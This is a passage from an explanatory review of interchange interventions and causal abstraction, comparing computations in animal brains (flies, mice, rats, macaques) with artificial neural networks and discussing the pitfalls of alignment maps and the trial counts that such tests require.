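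For example, suppose a downstream cell fires when its total input exceeds 5. One area always sends it 4, and another sends 0 or 2, depending on what the animal should do. The total is therefore 4 or 6, and the cell fires only at 6. If an experimenter silences the first area, the total falls to 0 or 2, and the cell never fires. Over the next few days, the cell might lower its threshold to 1. It would then fire whenever the second area sends 2, as it did before the silencing.

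In this example, the first area supplies a constant background and carries no information about the right response, but silencing it suggests that it does. An interchange intervention would give the correct result, because the area's value is 4 on every trial and swapping it changes nothing. Recovery after a lesion is harder to interpret on its own, since other areas may have taken over a function that the lost tissue had performed.

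### States that a system never visits

In the example, silencing gives the downstream cell input outside the range it normally receives. Artificial networks have the same problem, even though experimenters control them exactly. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions, including the rotated swaps of distributed alignment search, often produce states outside a network's natural range.

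Suppose the natural states of two units fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Combining the first value of (1, 0) with the second value of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the center. With enough swaps of this kind, some will leave the natural range unless the natural states fill a box whose sides line up with the units.

Moving a network's state in this way may do no harm if the next layer ignores the direction of the move, because the rest of the network then computes what it would have computed anyway. But the new state can also activate a pathway that the network never uses on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which this happens. It answers "A" whenever any of three hidden units is active. On natural examples of A, either the first or the second unit is active, and the third is always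 silent. The experimenters took an example of B and added the average difference between A and B to its state. The network answered "A", as intended, but only because the third unit had become active, so the answer was not evidence of how the network normally recognizes A.

The side effect can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a context signal below 1 never produced the answer "C" on natural examples. After the intervention, a signal above 0.75 was enough to produce it, so testing only weaker signals would not have revealed the side effect.

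To remedy this, Grant and colleagues use Grant's counterfactual latent loss, the penalty that keeps altered states close to natural states that have the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On artificial data, a version applied only to the coordinates carrying the variables reduced the mismatch from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 percent. The alignments found with this version also worked better on groups of examples that the search had not used.

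The penalty makes hidden routes less likely but can't rule them out, and it also removes deviations that would have been harmless. Grant and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report how far their interventions move a network from its natural states and to repeat the interventions in different contexts. The same advice applies to brains. An experimenter who records during stimulation can measure how far the resulting activity is from natural activity with the intended value, much as Abdeladim and colleagues did with their classifier. Electrical pulses would often do badly on this check because they cause unnatural synchrony.

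### How many trials a test needs

After each swap, the animal's response either agrees with the high-level model or doesn't. If the true interchange intervention accuracy is p, the number of independent trials needed to estimate it to within a margin e, with 95 percent confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

To estimate an accuracy near 0.8 with a margin of error of 0.05, the experimenter needs about 246 trials (3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025) for each variable at each site.

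In one experiment, Abdeladim and colleagues ran 100 stimulation trials per condition. That would give a margin of about 0.08. Reaching 0.05 would take two or three such sessions, and experimenters would have to find the same cells again each day. Each rat in Jiang and colleagues' study completed about 1,000 to 1,140 trials over the whole experiment, which is enough for about four combinations of variable and site.

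Trials from the same session are seldom fully independent, because an animal may be tired or inattentive for all of them. If a session has m trials and the correlation between them is ρ, the experimenter has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 trials per session and a correlation of only 0.02, the 246 trials become 733.

Showing that a swap works better than chance is much easier. If the true accuracy is 0.8 and guessing would give 0.5, 20 independent trials will produce a significant result about four times out of five. Choosing the right trials also reduces the number needed. The two circuits for the same-or-different task give different outputs on only half of all swaps, so only those swaps can help to decide between them.

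The animal's ordinary mistakes also limit the score. If a mouse answers correctly on 85 percent of normal trials, 80 percent accuracy after swaps is close to the highest possible score. The experimenter needs enough trials without stimulation to establish that limit.

Mapping how one cell affects another takes far more data. Hira and Isomura cite an estimate by Chettih and Harvey that a reliable result requires about 2,500 trials per pair of cells. At their rate of one stimulation per second, that takes 42 minutes for each stimulated cell, although each stimulation can test all recorded neighbors at once.

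### Finding good sites without stimulation

Researchers usually look for effective stimulation sites by trial and error, which uses up trials and may harm the tissue. In *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the effects of stimulation from resting activity. They recorded from 96 electrodes in a 4-millimeter square of prefrontal cortex while monkeys sat awake in the dark.

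Their method assumes that if one group of neurons drives another, the second group's activity contains traces of the first's. An analyst should then be able to reconstruct the first group's activity from the second's more accurately than the reverse. The researchers compared every pair of electrodes this way, then stimulated single electrodes for 120 milliseconds with a current too weak to move the eyes. The current had larger effects at electrodes that the method had linked strongly to the stimulated one, even after the researchers accounted for distance. The method also predicted the effects better than Granger causality did.

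The prediction covers how much activity changes at each electrode, but not whether it rises or falls. The monkeys also had no task, so the study can't show which sites would alter a decision. The prediction would still help an experimenter discard sites where stimulation is unlikely to have an effect. *Computational optimization of two-photon holographic stimulation sites in vivo* (2026) addresses a similar problem by computing where to aim light in the mouse hippocampus.

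Stimulating a good site may work better on some trials than on others. In one of the mouse experiments that Hira and Isomura review, stimulating visual cortex helped the animals detect faint patterns when their pupils were wide, a sign that they were engaged in the task.

### Which tests are possible in which animals

In fruit flies, researchers can set an entire small population to a new value, as they did with the heading signal. Mice are the best candidates for partial interchange interventions. An experimenter could record the cells that distinguish two remembered choices, excite several dozen of them during the delay, and check whether the choice changes as a high-level model predicts. The experimenter could make the same partial change in a network by replacing the activity of only a small share of its units. Removing the old pattern at the same time is harder because it requires a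 second protein that suppresses cells and a way to target each group separately.

Macaques can do more demanding tasks than mice, but the tools for controlling their brain activity are coarser. Microstimulation works best where neighboring cells represent similar things, as in touch cortex and face patches, where it can supply a chosen frequency or location. Researchers can also use drugs or light to suppress a patch's signal and test the effect. Holographic stimulation has begun in macaque visual cortex, though on a much smaller scale than in mice.

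In people, an electric current can disrupt or bias a variable, which is enough for tests like the one with the sheep. But no available method can copy a recorded activity pattern into chosen human neurons.

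## What matched interventions leave undecided

With more precise instruments, researchers could fill many of the gaps in the experiments so far. This table compares seven lines of work on five points that affect how much we can infer from a result about a shared computation.

| Experiment | Change in the brain | Held out from fitting? | Alignment map fixed beforehand? | Similar change in a network? | Rival model excluded? |
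|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron types in courting flies | signal removed | no | yes, by assignment | yes | no simpler model proposed |
| Cortical areas in licking mice | signal removed | mostly (strength of simulated light tuned to the results) | yes, by area and cell type | yes | no |
| Current in macaque object-recognition cortex | activity added | yes | yes, from recordings | yes | no |
| Pulses in macaque touch cortex | value set | no fitted model | yes, by pulse rate | no | partly (a code based on intervals between bursts) |
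| Heading in flies | value set | yes, for the trained network | yes, by anatomy | removal only | yes (separate totals of turns, winner-take-all) |
| Line attractor in mouse hypothalamus | value pushed along a line | yes | yes, from recordings | yes, in a model fitted to the same mice | partly (activity that fades quickly) |
| Strokes and damaged language models | signal removed | varies | no | yes, but in unmatched parts | no |

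The evidence is most complete for the fly's heading, and the missing test, setting the heading in a trained network, can be done entirely on a computer. But even with perfect instruments, researchers would still have to decide how much freedom to allow the alignment map, what to conclude when several incompatible models pass, and how detailed a shared model has to be.

### How much freedom the map may have

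A network doing the same-or-different task might have a layer that only copies the four inputs, which later layers turn into the right answer in some unknown way. The layer has 16 possible states, and an unrestricted map may relabel them in any way that keeps them distinct. One labelling describes each state by s₁₂, s₃₄, a₁ and a₃. This loses nothing, because a₂ follows from a₁ and s₁₂, and a₄ follows from a₃ and s₃₄. Another labelling uses s₁₃, s₂₄, a₁ and a₂.

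The swap that separated the two circuits can be repeated here, with (1,1,0,1) as the base and (0,1,1,1) as the source. With the first labelling, s₃₄ changes from 0 to 1 while a₃ stays at 0, so a₄ has to become 0. The layer then holds (1,1,0,0) and the network outputs 1, as H predicts. With the second labelling, s₂₄ is already 1, so nothing changes and the network outputs 0, as the rival predicts. The same reasoning works for every base and source, so the network has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1 for both circuits.

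The network may compute neither set of comparisons. The map computes them, and each swap in effect gives the later layers a new stimulus. This does not work on the first hidden layer of the thirteen-unit network, because that layer discards information about the inputs.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a general version in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If a network solves a task, then for any algorithm that solves the same task, some map aligns the two perfectly. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are, that each layer retains enough information to identify the input, that for any given output each layer has a state that can produce it, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

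The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train small reversible networks to serve as maps. On the same-or-different task, rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, while the nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in all three. The nonlinear maps even reached an IIA above 80 percent on a network with random connections.

The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to complete a sentence about two people with the name of the one who receives something. The nonlinear maps reached 100 percent on untrained models, which could not do the task.

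In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever interventions chosen using some map, however complicated, have the effects the algorithm predicts. They accept this because the map gives an experimenter control over the network. But they deny that every such claim explains much.

One of their examples is a circuit with two intermediate variables. The first is s₁₂. The second is the final answer, computed from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies it. A suitable map turns this circuit into H. But to make the change that counts as setting s₁₂ to 0, an experimenter has to rewire the second variable so that it depends only on a₃ and a₄. In a brain, that would mean changing a cell's inputs during a trial.

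For Geiger and colleagues, a good explanation also predicts what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike in that both pairs match or both don't. If the child uses H, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also be able to do the task with arrows in place of faces. A map that works only for the shapes and faces used to find it gives no reason to expect that the child will succeed with arrows.

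The learned maps of Sutter and colleagues worked on new sentences with familiar names, but failed when the test names differed from the training names. Testing generalization can therefore expose an overly flexible map, but the new cases have to differ in kind from the training examples, because ordinary held-out examples may be too easy. Researchers also can't use such tests to decide in advance which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to differ between tasks, and between brains and artificial systems.

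### Linear maps can mislead too

One might simply allow only linear maps, as most researchers do. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that this isn't enough. Suppose a language model's state consists of two numbers, g and n. For the subject "man" g is −1, for "woman" it is 1, and later layers ignore it. They choose the verb "are" if n is positive and "is" otherwise. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. Now describe the state with new coordinates:

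u = g and v = n − g

The old values are g = u and n = v + u. For "man", u is −1 and v is 0. Replacing that u with the u of "woman", which is 1, gives n = 0 + 1 = 1, so the model outputs "are". The reverse swap gives n = −3, and the model outputs "is". The map has merely connected a signal that the model ignores to one that it uses, which makes the model look as if it had a rule that women take plural verbs.

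*Parasite Features* describes a map of this kind in a language model with a billion parameters. The rule is implausible, and without intervention the model breaks it every time it writes "the woman is". A second case is more worrying because the false variable is plausible. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, adds two-digit numbers with over 99 percent accuracy, and researchers had suggested that it has a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing that variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

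Rotations could not find a carry variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map could. Two checks suggest that the variable it found was not a real carry. First, removing the two directions that the map used lowered accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, although this is not decisive because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Second, manipulating the same signal could change answers by amounts other than ten, which a carry never does.

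An experimenter could have exposed the false rule about verbs by moving the state only along the difference between the natural states for "man" and "woman". Those states differ only in g, so n would have stayed at −1 and the verb would have stayed singular. Experimenters can take the same precaution in animals by first recording how activity differs between two values of a variable and then stimulating only along that difference.

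Experiments on brains have mostly avoided these problems so far. Searching for a flexible map takes many thousands of swaps, far more than experimenters can perform in any animal, so they have had to choose their maps from anatomy or recordings. If better equipment made that many swaps possible, experiments on brains would face the same problems.

### When several models pass

Even with strict maps, more than one model can fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check every possibility. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the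 second".

Méloux and colleagues started from two candidate algorithms and tried to match their intermediate variables with every possible group of units. Both algorithms reached an IIA of 1, and the researchers found 159 perfect alignments in total after removing redundant ones. They also started from the network, looking for parts that computed XOR on their own, and found 85. The units of each part could be read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 interpretations.

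The larger number matters less for matched interventions because the search behind it compared interpretations with activity on ordinary inputs and did not swap any values. Many of the 159 alignments also place the same algorithm in different units. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions does not determine where a high-level variable is represented. This is a problem for locating the variable, but a brain and a network can share a model no matter where each represents its variables. It is more troubling that two different algorithms passed the same test.

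As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Choosing the simplest explanation did not reliably resolve the ambiguity, because several were often equally simple.

When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic functions at once, the number of interpretations fell, but going beyond four functions did not noticeably reduce it further. A brain area that serves many tasks may likewise allow fewer interpretations, so it would make sense to test a high-level model in animals that have learned more than one task. It is unknown whether the trend continues in anything as large as a brain.

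Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation must be unique. Someone who only wants to predict and control a network can accept any explanation that lets them do both. A stricter standard requires an explanation to account for the whole network and give causal reasons for anything it leaves out.

A brain and a network can share a model even when several models pass the tests. If H is a causal abstraction of both systems, its predictions hold in both, whichever other models also pass. But researchers should then say that the two share *a* computation, not *the* computation. They could also test every serious candidate in both systems and compare the lists of models that pass. If H passes in both but a rival passes only in the network, the systems differ in a way that testing H alone would have missed.

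### How much detail to ask for

A model can also pass because it contains too little detail. A model with only inputs and outputs fits any two systems that behave alike. At the other extreme, every network is a perfect model of itself, but *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such a model is not very useful. The courtship network is close to this extreme because nobody has proposed a simpler model of it.

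Each intermediate variable makes the claim stronger only if someone tests it. Suppose a system computes s₁₂, compares it with a₃, and then compares the result with a₄. This system gives the same answers as H and agrees with H on every swap of s₁₂, so both fit a model that has s₁₂ as its only intermediate variable. Only a test of s₃₄ can show the difference, because this system never compares the third and fourth objects with each other.

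The vibration experiments have a similar limitation, because nobody has intervened to set the remembered frequency. Until someone does, the intervention evidence doesn't favor a model that includes this frequency over one that omits it.

Researchers also disagree about how much biological detail a network can leave out and still explain a brain. On one influential view, a model explains a mechanism only if its parts, their activities and their organization correspond to those of the real system. Artificial networks seem to fail this requirement because their units usually don't produce spikes, and a single unit can excite some neighbors and inhibit others.

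Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that abstract networks can nevertheless be mechanistic models of brains. They point out that experimenters leave things out as well. Anyone who describes a neuron by its firing rate has already ignored the exact timing of its spikes and most of its chemistry. Two monkeys' brains don't match cell for cell either, yet neuroscientists treat them as examples of one mechanism. Cao and Yamins therefore restate the requirement with two conditions:

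- The model must run. Given new inputs of the kind the animal receives, it has to produce the behavior in question.
- The map from the model to an animal must be of the same kind as the maps that relate one animal to another.

The first condition preserves more detail than one might expect. A model that represents each visual area by a single number can describe how areas influence each other, but it can't recognize a dog from the pixels of a photograph. The second condition excludes some models that work. In principle, one enormous layer of units can compute almost anything that a network with many layers can, but the map from that layer to the successive stages of the visual system would look nothing like a map between two monkeys' visual systems.

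Neither condition requires an intervention, so a model could satisfy both and still fail when an experimenter silences part of it. But Cao and Yamins picture the brain and the network as two detailed systems that share a simpler description. This is close to the idea of two systems sharing H, and interventions would be a natural third condition.

Gur (2023), in *There is a fundamental, unbridgeable gap between DNNs and the visual cortex*, writes that the units of deep neural networks (DNNs) have almost nothing in common with neurons, and that these networks can at best label what they are shown, whereas people see whole objects in detail. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, trace much of the disagreement over that question to different standards for explanation. People who demand an accurate account of the causal structure will find these networks inadequate,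 but those who want insight into how recognition could work may be satisfied with much less.

They advise judging a model only on the features that its users attribute to the brain. A mismatch between the number of units in a network layer and the number of neurons in a visual area is no objection, because nobody claims that the two numbers are equal. But many researchers claim that successive layers correspond to successive areas, so Sexton and Love's experiments, which fed brain recordings into a network, are a fair challenge to that claim.

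Matched interventions can settle part of this dispute one detail at a time, by testing whether a model that leaves out a detail still predicts the interventions it is supposed to cover. The networks fitted to simulated cortex could leave out spikes and still predict them, but could not leave out Dale's law (each cell only excites or only inhibits). Gur's general complaint about missing detail therefore holds for some details but not others, at least for that task and that way of silencing.

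The answer also depends on the intervention. Cao and Yamins accept that a drug that acts on a brain will not act on an artificial network. This difference matters for a model meant to predict the drug's effects, but not for a high-level model of object recognition.

### Comparing brains with other brains

Cao and Yamins's second condition gives a practical standard, because researchers can measure how well one animal predicts another. Thobani and colleagues did this for neural activity, using recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice that saw 118 stimuli. Pairing individual neurons across mice predicted activity worst. Ordinary regression did better, and a map that accounted for how neurons nonlinearly turn input into firing did best. In human fMRI data, regression did best, perhaps because the scanner's resolution is too low to show the nonlinearity.

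If two mice don't match neuron for neuron, a network shouldn't have to match a brain that way either. But a good map between two animals should exist in both directions, and researchers often test only one when they compare networks with brains. Thobani and colleagues also predicted the networks' activity from the brain's, which can reveal features that a network has and the brain lacks. In the human data, predicting the brain from the networks barely distinguished topographic networks from ordinary ones, while predicting the networks from the brain clearly favored the topographic ones.

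The same standard could apply to interventions. Researchers would fit a map between two animals' undisturbed neural activity, set the same high-level variable to the same value in both, and count how often the result in one predicts the result in the other. They would then repeat the test with a network replacing one animal. If animals predict each other on 75 percent of trials and the network predicts them on 70 percent, the network does nearly as well as another animal. No experiment in the table includes this animal-to-animal comparison.

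Animals of one species may also solve the same task differently. In 2024 Marino Pagan, Carlos Brody and colleagues reported evidence of this in rats that listened to a stream of sound pulses. Each pulse came from the left or right and was high or low in pitch. Depending on a cue, the rat had to report either the more common side or the more common pitch, and ignore the other feature.

Suppose a pulse pushes neural activity in the direction i, and the circuit then keeps only the part of this push that lies along another direction, s. The pulse adds

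s · i

to the evidence. If both directions are (1, 0), it adds 1. A rat that should ignore the pulse can change i to (0, 1), so that the input arrives differently, or change s to (0, 1), so that the circuit handles the same input differently. Both reduce the product to 0. Pagan and colleagues divided changes to the input into two kinds, which makes three basic solutions, and showed that under their assumptions any network that does the task uses some mixture of them. All the rats performed well, but their brain activity and their choices pointed to different mixtures. Interventions in individual rats would be a good way to check this inference.

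Averaging across such animals can be misleading. Suppose a swap reverses the choice on 90 percent of trials in half of the rats and on 10 percent in the other half. The average is 50 percent, which describes none of the rats, and a network that chose at random after the swap would match it. The courtship experiment can't rule out a milder version of this problem, because each male had at most one neuron type (or one pair) silenced, and the network agreed most closely with averages over males.

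Differences between individuals also limit how detailed a shared model can be. All of Pagan's rats may fit a model in which only the relevant pulses add to a total. But if the rats ignore the irrelevant pulses in different ways, a model that specifies one of those ways cannot be true of every rat, and a network that fails to match that model may still resemble some of the rats.
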